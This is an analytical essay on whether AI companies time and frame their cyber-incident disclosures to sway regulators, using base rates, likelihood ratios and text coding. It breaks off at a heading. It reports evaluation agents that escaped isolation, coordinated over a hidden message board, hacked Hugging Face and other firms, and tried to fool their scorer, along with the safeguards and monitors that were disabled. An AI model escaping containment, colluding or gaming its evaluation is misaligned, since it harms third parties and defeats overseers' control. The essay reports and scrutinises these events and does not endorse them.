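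Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Nvidia and its co-signatories admit in their letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can control them after release. Google and OpenAI signed even though their closed models would gain customers if Chinese open models disappeared. Their signatures are therefore better evidence than Nvidia's that a ban would be a mistake, but they aren't conclusive, since both companies also publish open models and may have wanted to look friendlier than Anthropic.

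The soundness of an argument, unlike the reliability of testimony, doesn't depend on who makes it. Nvidia argues in its letter that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can find weaknesses first. Nvidia would make money if legislators believed this, but whether it is true depends on how quickly defenders can repair what they find. Maintainers have been slow to patch Glasswing's discoveries, which is better evidence about that than anything in Nvidia's financial accounts.

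## Test whether the date is more than coincidence

An interest in regulation gives a company a reason to time a disclosure, but it doesn't show that the company did so. If a developer held a finished report until the week of a committee vote, comparing the release date with the legislative calendar may reveal it. But legislators now deal with AI so often that a company with no such plan will also publish near votes and hearings, and a critic looking for a match will nearly always find one.

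The critic should therefore make two lists before comparing them. One should contain every cyber-capability disclosure the company made in the period, including those that drew no complaints. The other should contain policy events that could have influenced the company's choice of date, such as committee votes, hearings and deadlines for public comment. It should include only events that already had a date when the company published, because a company can't time a disclosure around a vote that hasn't been scheduled. This rule also excludes events that the disclosure caused. For example, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes Senator Josh Hawley's September 2026 inquiry into OpenAI about the July intrusion at Hugging Face. That inquiry can't explain why anyone disclosed the intrusion in July.

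For each disclosure, the critic needs to know when the event happened, when the developer found out, when it published, and whether someone else published first. These dates often take time to become public. Three days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

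The critic should then look for other causes of the publication date. Companies publish system cards when they launch models, and a law may set a deadline. A company that has found a flaw in someone else's software usually waits up to 90 days for a fix before publishing it. Security researchers save their findings for conferences. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described its agents' secret message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. When a company is about to sell shares to the public, its lawyers decide what it may say and which risks it must list.

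Sometimes a journalist sets the date of a disclosure. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) included Anthropic's response that it was investigating the report.

### How often dates match by chance

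Suppose a critic counts a match whenever a disclosure falls within seven days of a policy event, before or after. Each event then covers 15 days of the year, so an event placed at random misses a given disclosure with probability 1 − 15/365. If there are N such events in a year, the chance that at least one of them lands near the disclosure is

P = 1 − (1 − 15/365)^N.

To use this as evidence about motive, the critic also has to estimate how often a company that times its disclosures would produce a match. A generous estimate is 90 per cent. Dividing that by P gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a match is if the company timed its disclosure than if it didn't. The last column below shows how strongly a reader who began with a 30 per cent suspicion would suspect deliberate timing after seeing a match.

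| Policy events in the year | Matches by chance | Likelihood ratio | A 30 per cent suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 2.3 | 49% |
| 24 | 63% | 1.4 | 38% |
| 40 | 81% | 1.1 | 32% |

Two events a month is a modest count for a subject that occupies Congress, the White House, several state legislatures and the European Union. At that rate, a match can only be weak evidence of deliberate timing. Even if a company that timed its disclosures matched an event every time, a match would be only 1.6 times as likely for that company as for one that didn't.

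A critic can improve the test by counting only disclosures made on the day of an event or in the seven days before it, because a company that wants to influence a vote has to publish first. With 24 events, this cuts the chance of a coincidence from 63 to 41 per cent. If a strategic company would still publish in that window 90 per cent of the time, a disclosure there now raises a 30 per cent suspicion of strategic timing to 48 per cent.

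Looking at several disclosures helps more. Under the original 15-day rule, five disclosures would all match by chance about 10 per cent of the time. If a company timed every disclosure and matched nine times in ten, all five would match 59 per cent of the time. Five matches would therefore raise a 30 per cent suspicion to 71 per cent. But if one of the five misses, the suspicion is only 32 per cent, because a company that times its disclosures should rarely miss. The list has to include the dull disclosures, because a critic who remembers the four matches and forgets the miss will be far too confident.

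Choosing the events afterwards weakens the evidence even more. A critic who starts from a publication date and then searches the news will accept a hearing, a leaked draft, a governor's signature, a summit or a senator's speech. N should therefore include every event the critic would have accepted, not just the one they found. With 100 acceptable events a year, more than 98 per cent of random dates match. If the critic also widens the window to two weeks either side, 40 events a year are enough to match 96 per cent of dates.

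A critic can easily read a motive into the timing of any company's disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that Google issued a warning about hackers and AI in May 2026, shortly after the Commerce Department had announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The closeness of those dates is not evidence that Google issued the warning to show officials how useful the company was.

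The formula also assumes that policy events fall at random, but they cluster. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a few weeks around July 2026 in which opponents of data centres held 142 protests on one day, technology companies published their letter on open weights, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed another letter asking the government to help pace automated AI research. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, and a bill against distillation. Any disclosure in those weeks would have matched something, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence of deliberate timing.

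### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic detected the activity of GTG-1002, the Chinese group that used Claude Code, in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims. It published its account on 13 November, about seven weeks after those ten days ended, so it could have chosen the date. The dispute over whether Anthropic exaggerated that account doesn't affect this timeline.

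Anthropic's other reports suggest that the wait was normal. In June 2025 Anthropic identified an earlier case, in which an attacker used Claude but directed it much more closely. It reported that case on 27 August, 58 to 87 days later. The delay for GTG-1002 was about 59 days, at the short end of that range. According to *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026), the September 2026 threat report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, so some of those cases may have waited up to nine months. Anthropic promised in November to release such reports regularly, but it doesn't seem to follow a fixed schedule, so a deliberately chosen date is harder to spot.

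The obvious policy event is the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a block on those laws from a budget bill. In mid-November Republican leaders in the House tried to revive the block by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and on 18 November President Trump called for a single federal standard. His call came five days after Anthropic's report, so it counts as a match under the 15-day rule.

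The match is poor, though. Trump's post wasn't publicly scheduled, so Anthropic could have timed its disclosure around it only if somebody had told the company it was coming. The defence bill is a better candidate because Congress passes one every year, usually in December, and lobbyists could have expected a fight over its contents. But the argument about preemption had been going on since the spring and continued through 2026, so almost any date in that period falls close to some part of it.

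A closer match in dates wouldn't support LeCun's accusation either. Anthropic was lobbying against preemption, so a frightening report might have helped it preserve state laws like SB 53. But LeCun claimed that the purpose was to regulate open-weight models out of existence, and SB 53 doesn't do that. A critic who wants to use the preemption fight as evidence needs a different theory, that Anthropic published the report to protect transparency laws, though the report didn't mention them.

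Other theories fit the date too. The federal government reopened on the night of 12 November after a 43-day shutdown, so perhaps Anthropic waited until Congress could pay attention. On 18 November, the same day as Trump's post, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so perhaps Anthropic was advertising to investors. On 24 November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so perhaps it was preparing customers for a new model. Any of these theories would be worth taking seriously if an internal document supported it, but we can't choose between them from the dates alone.

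### Warnings that arrive with products

Sacks has also claimed that Anthropic tends to bring out an alarming study whenever it launches a product. This is true of its system cards, as it is of every other developer's, because a card comes out with the model it describes, as SB 53 now requires. A company would publish the card on launch day whether it was sincere or calculating, so the date is not evidence of either (its likelihood ratio is 1).

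Accidents during testing also tend to happen before launches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that developers run safety tests before release because they don't yet know what a model can do. A company that honestly reports what went wrong in its tests will therefore often have bad news to report around the time it launches a product.

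To test Sacks's claim, a critic would have to exclude system cards and restricted releases and count only threat reports and incident reports, which a developer can usually publish on any day. The share published near a model launch should still be compared with chance. If a company launches nine models a year at random, 31 per cent of its other publications will fall within a week of a launch. The critic should also run the same count for OpenAI and Google, since a habit that every developer shares can't be evidence of a strategy peculiar to Anthropic.

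System cards don't rule out one version of the claim. A company chooses its launch date, so it could schedule a launch, with the card attached, for the week of a hearing. To support this version, the critic would need to compare launch dates with the policy calendar and explain why a company would risk losing customers to a competitor by moving a launch for a hearing.

### Four delays in 2026

The incidents in which developers' own models broke into real systems provide a different kind of evidence. A company that wanted to frighten legislators would publish such an incident itself, when it chose, before the victim or a newspaper did.

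| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told whom, and when | Time from knowing to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI on 21 July | 1 day |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | 6 days |
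| Gemini at three companies | May | End of July | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI model in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | At most 84 days |

In the first case, Hugging Face had already described the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had informed the police. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reproduces the chronology that OpenAI later presented. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own models were responsible. On 19 July it discovered that they had escaped from the test environment. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating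 the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its admission on 21 July.

One day between knowing and disclosing is too short for concealment, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting because the victim and the police were already looking for the attacker. The date therefore fits imminent exposure better than a search for publicity. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five days between the two companies' announcements, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts about ten from the intrusion. Neither figure measures how long OpenAI kept quiet after it knew. But the one-day figure depends on what counts as knowing, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble.

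OpenAI also published updates on 28 and 29 July, gave its conference talk on 5 August and released a technical report on 26 August. A critic who counts these and the first disclosure separately gets five chances to match one incident to a policy event. Using the first date is safer, with a later one added only if the company then revealed something serious it had withheld.

Anthropic's delay looks long counted from April but short counted from July. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began a review on 23 July that eventually covered 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, had identified the three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet, so concealment is a poor explanation for what it did after 24 July. It hadn't concealed the incidents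 during the previous three months either, because it hadn't looked for them.

Publicity-seeking doesn't explain Anthropic's date well either, since OpenAI's admission prompted the search. That admission may also have made Anthropic's easier, because the second company to confess usually gets less of the blame. Anthropic also couldn't be sure the incidents would stay secret, because Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, and two of the victims knew about them.

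Google had the same opportunity but didn't take it. At the end of July, Irregular told Google about the May intrusions, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports, but it didn't tell the public until the Journal asked. It explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped when it realised the systems were real, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, disagreed, saying that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

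Google said nothing publicly about the episode for seven weeks, until a journalist reported it. That is what we would expect from a company that wanted to avoid attention, though Google may have sincerely thought the episode too minor to announce. By then, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), it was one of the only AI laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. If disclosing frightening incidents were a reliable way to obtain favourable rules, Google had a good opportunity and didn't use it.

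The Medicare case is the hardest to interpret because we don't know when OpenAI discovered the access. The 84 days are counted from the access, so if OpenAI found out late, as Anthropic did, it might have told the Australian government almost immediately. If it found out in June, it either spent twelve weeks investigating or withheld the news. A desire for publicity is a poor explanation either way, because a company that wants to alarm the public has no reason to wait twelve weeks and then write to an official.

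These delays count against the idea that developers rush to publicise break-ins by their own models. They are less useful for judging threat reports, where the culprit is someone else and the developer can take credit for catching them. The table also leaves out any incident that a company has kept hidden, so it understates concealment.

These disclosures are not independent of each other. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its records, and A News notes that Irregular was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A critic who finds several such disclosures close together in a busy legislative season would count the same cause several times by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

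A company also has less choice of date when little time passes between learning something and disclosing it. Suppose again that there are 24 policy events a year and that a company has six days to spare, as Anthropic had in July. If it tried to publish within a week of an event, it could do so 76 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for a company that ignored the calendar. Publication that close to an event would therefore raise a 30 per cent suspicion of deliberate timing to only about 34 per cent. With the seven weeks Anthropic had before its espionage report, a company could publish within a week of an event 99 per cent of the time if it tried, but the suspicion would rise only to 40 per cent.

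### How researchers have caught strategic timing elsewhere

Researchers in other fields have found convincing evidence of strategic timing. The closest comparison is with companies that lose their customers' data. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied breaches that American firms announced between 2008 and 2018. They used the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the business news was each day, and focused on the variation that firms could have predicted. When this predictable busyness was one standard deviation higher, firms announced 4.44 per cent more breaches. The effect was stronger for severe breaches and for those with internal causes.

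The firms had a good reason to announce breaches on busy news days. An announcement cost the typical firm $347 million in market value on an average news day, but $85 million on a day when the news was one standard deviation busier. *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022) reports the researchers' recommendation that legislators cut the deadline for announcing a breach from 30 days to three. Foerderer told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2022) that longer deadlines give companies more opportunity to plan.

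In a similar study, *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) asked whether Israel timed attacks on Palestinians for when American television would be too busy to cover them. They took events such as elections and inaugurations from political and sports calendars for 2001 to 2011 and checked which had dominated the news. Their main finding was that Israel attacked on 53.2 per cent of the days before such events and 38.7 per cent of other days, according to Zhuravskaya's *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017).

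Durante and Zhuravskaya also looked at cases where they expected to find no timing. Targeted killings, which the Israeli army considers too urgent to postpone, didn't follow the American news, and neither did Palestinian attacks. The pattern appeared only when Israel used heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so to produce bad publicity. A critic of AI companies could borrow this method by comparing disclosures that have a legal deadline with voluntary threat reports. If only the voluntary reports clustered before votes, coincidence would be a much weaker explanation.

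Accounting researchers David Aboody and Ron Kasznik studied company announcements in the 1990s. Executives often receive stock options that let them buy shares later at the price on the day of the award, so they gain if the price is low that day. The researchers examined 2,039 awards to chief executives at 572 firms that made them on almost the same date every year (Buell 1999). The firms tended to release bad news before the award and hold good news until afterwards. For an average award of 65,000 options, each dollar off the share price was worth about $44,200 to the executive.

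The fixed schedule was essential because it meant that the executives hadn't moved the award to suit the news. *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* examined awards without a fixed schedule and found that share prices tended to fall before them and rise afterwards. Part of this pattern came from movements in the whole market, which executives could hardly have predicted. The study therefore concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the award dates retroactively, once they knew when the price had been low.

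Critics of AI companies face the same difficulty because they mostly have to rely on the developer's word for when it discovered an incident. The SEC's 1992 disclosure rules gave Aboody and Kasznik enough information to work out the exact award dates. California's incident reports might contain comparable information about AI companies, but the state receives them in confidence.

Legal rules can also reduce strategic timing of disclosures. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* found that chief executives released more good news before exercising options and selling the shares, and more bad news before exercising options and keeping the shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US corporate reform law, reduced this behaviour but didn't end it.

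These studies each had hundreds or thousands of observations, but AI developers have so far made only a few dozen disclosures that anyone would argue about. If a company timed every disclosure and matched 90 per cent of the time, a critic would need about 16 disclosures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the timing, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the company timed only a quarter of its disclosures, which seems more realistic, the critic would need more than 300.

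The outcomes are also harder to measure. Foerderer and Schuetz used share prices to measure how much a busy news day benefited a company. We have no similar daily measure of senators' opinions of open-weight models, so we can't tell whether a well-timed warning would work.

A single document could make up for much of this. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in the British government, wrote to her superiors that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Zhuravskaya cites the leaked memo alongside her statistics. The memo proves intent in one case of timing, whereas 11 years of daily data on military operations could only suggest it.

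## Read what the report emphasises and what it leaves out

A company that has to disclose an incident quickly can still choose how to describe it. OpenAI had little time to choose when to make its admission about Hugging Face, but its staff decided which facts to put first and which to leave for later.

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text. By that definition, even an honest account has a frame, so a critic has to show that a sincere company would probably have written the report differently. Five questions help with this.

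1. Who is the grammatical agent, meaning the person or thing that performs the verb? "The model escaped" and "we left the model a way out" can describe the same event, and "the safeguards were disabled" names nobody.
2. Does the headline claim match the technical document? The "thousands" of severe flaws in Anthropic's launch posts for Mythos Preview, for example, had no matching count in the system card.
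3. Which causes under its own control does the company state? It chooses its test settings and staffing, but it can describe the growing ability of AI models as if that simply happened to it.
4. Is a policy request or a product attached?
5. What would a reader need in order to disagree? If only the company holds the necessary records, the reader has to take its word.

Victims, investigators and critics also choose their words, so a reader should put the same questions to them.

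### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a research model for internal use. OpenAI ran many copies of them as agents, programs that pursue a task on their own over many steps. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal server.

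Some agents used that server to leave each other messages and then to get online. They found passwords that people had accidentally exposed. From 11 to 13 July, they used these passwords and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its systems. OpenAI later reported that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The four main accounts are Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI's later technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The accounts differ most on the safeguards OpenAI had switched off, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), and on why the isolation failed.

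| Account | Disabled safeguards | Failed isolation | Request or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Nothing, since it didn't know whose model had attacked it | Nothing about the test; admits two weak points in its own systems | Advises defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Says it ran the test without its usual classifiers | Calls the environment "highly isolated"; says the models got out through an unknown flaw | Invites defenders to apply for access to its models |
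| OpenAI, 26 August | Says it disabled them to measure the models' true capabilities | Describes shared passwords, earlier breakouts and missed signals | Urges organisations to use more AI in defence |
| METR, 26 August | Says classifiers were off and would probably have blocked many actions | Explains how agents communicated; did not assess the safeguards | Favours early investigations by outsiders |

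None of the four contains a request for a law.

### What OpenAI put first

OpenAI gave its July statement a bland title, in which it and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title omits that OpenAI's models were the intruders. OpenAI was much more dramatic in the text, where it called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and reproduced a chart from the UK's AI Security Institute showing how well recent models carry out long attacks.

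The passage on what happened has 15 sentences. The models are the subject of seven, in which they find flaws, get online and steal data. OpenAI or its staff are the subject of four, in which they measure capabilities, discover the activity, work with Hugging Face and feel grateful. Making the models the subject is accurate, because no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But a reader learns in detail what the models did wrong and very little about the decisions that made it possible.

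OpenAI mentioned the disabled safeguards three times and explained that it wanted to know the most its models could do, which a test can't measure if the model refuses the task. The serious omission from its first statement is the failure to keep the agents isolated. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared server. The staff rebuilt the server and tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were online again by the next day.

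The term "pre-release" also made the incident sound more like a product preview than it was. OpenAI used it for the second model, which it said was "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the term. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A company trying to advertise its next model would have had little reason to clarify this.

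Hugging Face's notice also gave advice that suits its business, which includes hosting open-weight models. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It then advised other defenders to have a model ready that they could run on their own machines. The advice is still sensible, and Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

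### What came out in August

OpenAI's technical report lists many earlier problems. During training in May, agents began leaving each other notes on the shared server, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen both the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios opened its story by saying OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

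OpenAI may not have connected these events by 21 July. It says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. It disclosed the May message boards in its conference talk, about two weeks after 21 July. Haste or embarrassment explains the earlier omission better than a plan to frighten legislators does, because agents that had been secretly cooperating since May are more alarming than a single breakout.

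The technical report isn't always frank. One heading describes the tests as taking place "in a secure environment", a few pages before the account of how agents got out. In the section on the models' behaviour, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI leaves the missing safeguards and the decision on 27 June out of that list, though it covers both elsewhere.

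OpenAI was sometimes franker in its public post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), than in the technical report it published the same day. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in the post. There it also made itself the subject of the sentence about safeguards, writing that "we did not extend the powerful safeguards" on its public models to all its internal tests. It admitted that it had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests either. It estimated that the monitoring system it had since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

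### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI's first statement referred to "the models" and sometimes "the model", so readers couldn't tell whether one program had attacked Hugging Face or hundreds. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most had no part in it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

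METR also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents broke in. In July, OpenAI said they were after the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by a forbidden route, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's August post gives both explanations. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", and later says that most agents already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't perform. A reader who stopped at the first explanation would think the agents were stealing the answers, which is a simpler and less strange motive than the one METR found.

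To dispute METR's findings, a reader would need the records it used, which were the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI holds these records and has published only excerpts. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the material. They warned that the model made mistakes and might have presented the agents too charitably.

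OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. But METR had also edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments, and acknowledged being aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stood by its numbers and conclusions, and they are still good evidence, but the report's tone is poor evidence of how serious outsiders thought the incident was, because OpenAI had some influence over it.

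The agreed scope also left gaps. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether training caused the behaviour. METR could report that the classifiers were off, but its scope did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI for that information.

### Publicity, a containment failure or a warning

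John Thickstun, the Cornell researcher who traced OpenAI's messaging back to GPT-2, told the Hindustan Times that this was "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI". The documents partly support him. OpenAI's July statement emphasised how capable its models were and ended by encouraging defenders to try them. But the alarming part of the story, an autonomous attack of many thousands of actions, came from Hugging Face, which reported it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved.

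The documents give much less support to Thickstun's claim that OpenAI wants "privileged regulatory status". OpenAI asked for no licence or exemption. The closest it came to arguing for restrictions on rivals was predicting, in the August post, that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. The Hindustan Times thought the messaging had worked "to an extent", because members of Congress proposed a mandatory kill switch for AI systems days later. But that bill would impose a duty on OpenAI, so it is a poor example of privileged status.

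Other experts regard the incident as a containment failure. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that cybersecurity specialists told TechCrunch the agent might not have been able to "go rogue" without a vulnerability in the test's security. The August documents support this reading better than the July statement did. OpenAI had disabled safeguards, given agents a shared route out, and let testing continue after clear signs of trouble. When it later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software used with its public ChatGPT models, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests.

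That result comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in telling customers that its products are safer than its experiments. METR also thought that classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't test this. Even if both are right, poor containment explains only part of the incident. The agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws, and a weaker model in the same environment would probably have stayed inside. People who call this a containment failure and people who call it evidence of dangerous capability are often describing different causes, both of which were necessary.

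Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer called the idea that the incident was a marketing stunt "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and become involved in a police matter. Later documents strengthen this argument by adding details that a company seems to have little reason to stage. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, and OpenAI's own chronology shows that the warning signs went back to May.

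But few serious critics need to claim that OpenAI staged anything, because a company can suffer a real accident and then describe it in the way that helps it most. Platformer considered this version too, and doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control. That is a good reason to think OpenAI didn't want the incident, but we can't infer from it how OpenAI would describe the incident afterwards, when the harm was already done and a flattering description wouldn't add to it.

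The three readings conflict less than they seem to. The attack was real, OpenAI's own decisions made it possible, and in its first statement OpenAI emphasised the models' abilities more than those decisions. The documents don't show that it did so to influence regulation.

### Why wording is weak evidence of motive

Alarming words are what we would expect after a real emergency. "Unprecedented" was a reasonable description on 21 July, before the earlier intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's models became public. It is still reasonable for an attack by 700 cooperating agents. If a company running a campaign would use the word 90 per cent of the time after such an incident, and a sincere one 75 per cent of the time, reading it should raise a 30 per cent suspicion of a campaign to only 34 per cent. (These percentages are invented too.)

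Engineers, press officers and lawyers may also write different parts of a company's document. OpenAI says that outside lawyers were key partners in its response, and The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability. A lawyer who prefers "safeguards were not enabled" to "we turned off the safeguards" may be thinking about a lawsuit rather than AI policy.

The same person may write differently in different places. One of the investigators who produced METR's careful report called the attack "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. The facts and the investigator's opinion could be the same in both, but a writer can express more alarm in a blog post than in an official report.

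Readers also tend to find the motive they expect. A suspicious reader sees an advertisement to investors when OpenAI stresses its models' abilities, and an advertisement to customers when it stresses that its public safeguards would have prevented the attack. A sympathetic reader can find candour in both. The Center for AI Safety, which argues for deliberately slowing AI development, wrote that the models "escaped containment" and that the attack "demonstrates misalignment". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, even though the attack had hit his own employer.

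### Coding the text blind

A critic can reduce this bias by asking two people to classify sentences independently, without knowing who wrote them. The critic first writes the classification rules, removes names and dates, and mixes in sentences about other incidents. In this example, two imaginary readers give imaginary answers about whether each sentence states a cause or decision under the developer's control. One of the sentences comes from OpenAI's account of separate incidents at two outside testing firms.

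| Sentence or part of one | Source (hidden from readers) | Who or what acts | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the model searched for and successfully found ways to gain access to secret information" | OpenAI, July | The model | No | No |
| "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment" | OpenAI, July | The tests | No | No |
| "These deployment safeguards were intentionally not enabled during this evaluation" | OpenAI, July | Nobody named | Yes | Yes |
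| "the on-call response staff advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required" | OpenAI, technical report | The company's staff | Yes | Yes |
| "we did not extend the powerful safeguards" | OpenAI, August post | The company | Yes | Yes |
| "their guardrails had been removed" | Center for AI Safety | Nobody named | Yes | Yes |
| "testing configurations and controls combined with the advancing capabilities of the recent models" | OpenAI, other incidents | Settings and capabilities | Yes | No |
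| "hundreds of agents pivoted from other workstreams to start uploading malicious datasets" | METR | The agents | No | No |

The readers agree on seven sentences out of eight, or 87.5 per cent, but they would agree on some by luck. Reader A answers yes five times and reader B four times, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree half the time:

(5/8 × 4/8) + (3/8 × 4/8) = 0.5.

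Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining gap the readers have closed:

κ = (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A value of 0.75 would usually count as good, though a real study would need far more than eight sentences. The disagreement also reveals a gap in the instructions. The seventh sentence names both the test settings and the models' progress as causes, so the critic should tell readers how to classify a mixed cause and have them start again on new text.

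The critic should reveal the sources and count the sentences about the company's own decisions only after that. A low share of such sentences means little on its own, because any company might want to avoid embarrassment. It would be more suspicious if the share fell in statements published shortly before votes but stayed level in statements about similar incidents at other times. As with publication dates, the critic should make the same count for Google and Anthropic before treating a pattern as specific to OpenAI.

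## Weigh what the disclosure cost the company

A company can publish an alarming statement at almost no cost, but it loses money when a product is blocked or a launch is abandoned. Defenders of AI developers point to such losses and argue that no company would hurt itself for a lobbying campaign. This argument works only if an insincere company would have refused to accept the loss, which requires that the company foresaw the loss, bore it itself, and had little hope of recovering it.

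Suppose a company expects an alarming disclosure to bring it $400 million through extra sales and helpful rules, but it would lose $2 billion if the government responded by blocking the model. If it thinks the chance of a block is 5 per cent, its expected loss is $100 million, and it would publish even if it didn't believe its own warning. If it thinks the chance is 30 per cent, the expected loss is $600 million. A company that cared only about money would then keep quiet, but one that also wanted to warn people might still publish. The company has to decide before it knows what the government will do, so a cost it didn't expect shows at most that it miscalculated.

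A company may even gain from a cost that its rivals share, as Salop and Scheffman's theory implies. Voluntary commitments that a company can rewrite are also weak signals, because it gives up little by making them. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the risk level it calls ASL-4 by the time it had a model at the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without fully keeping the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.

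### The export order of June 2026

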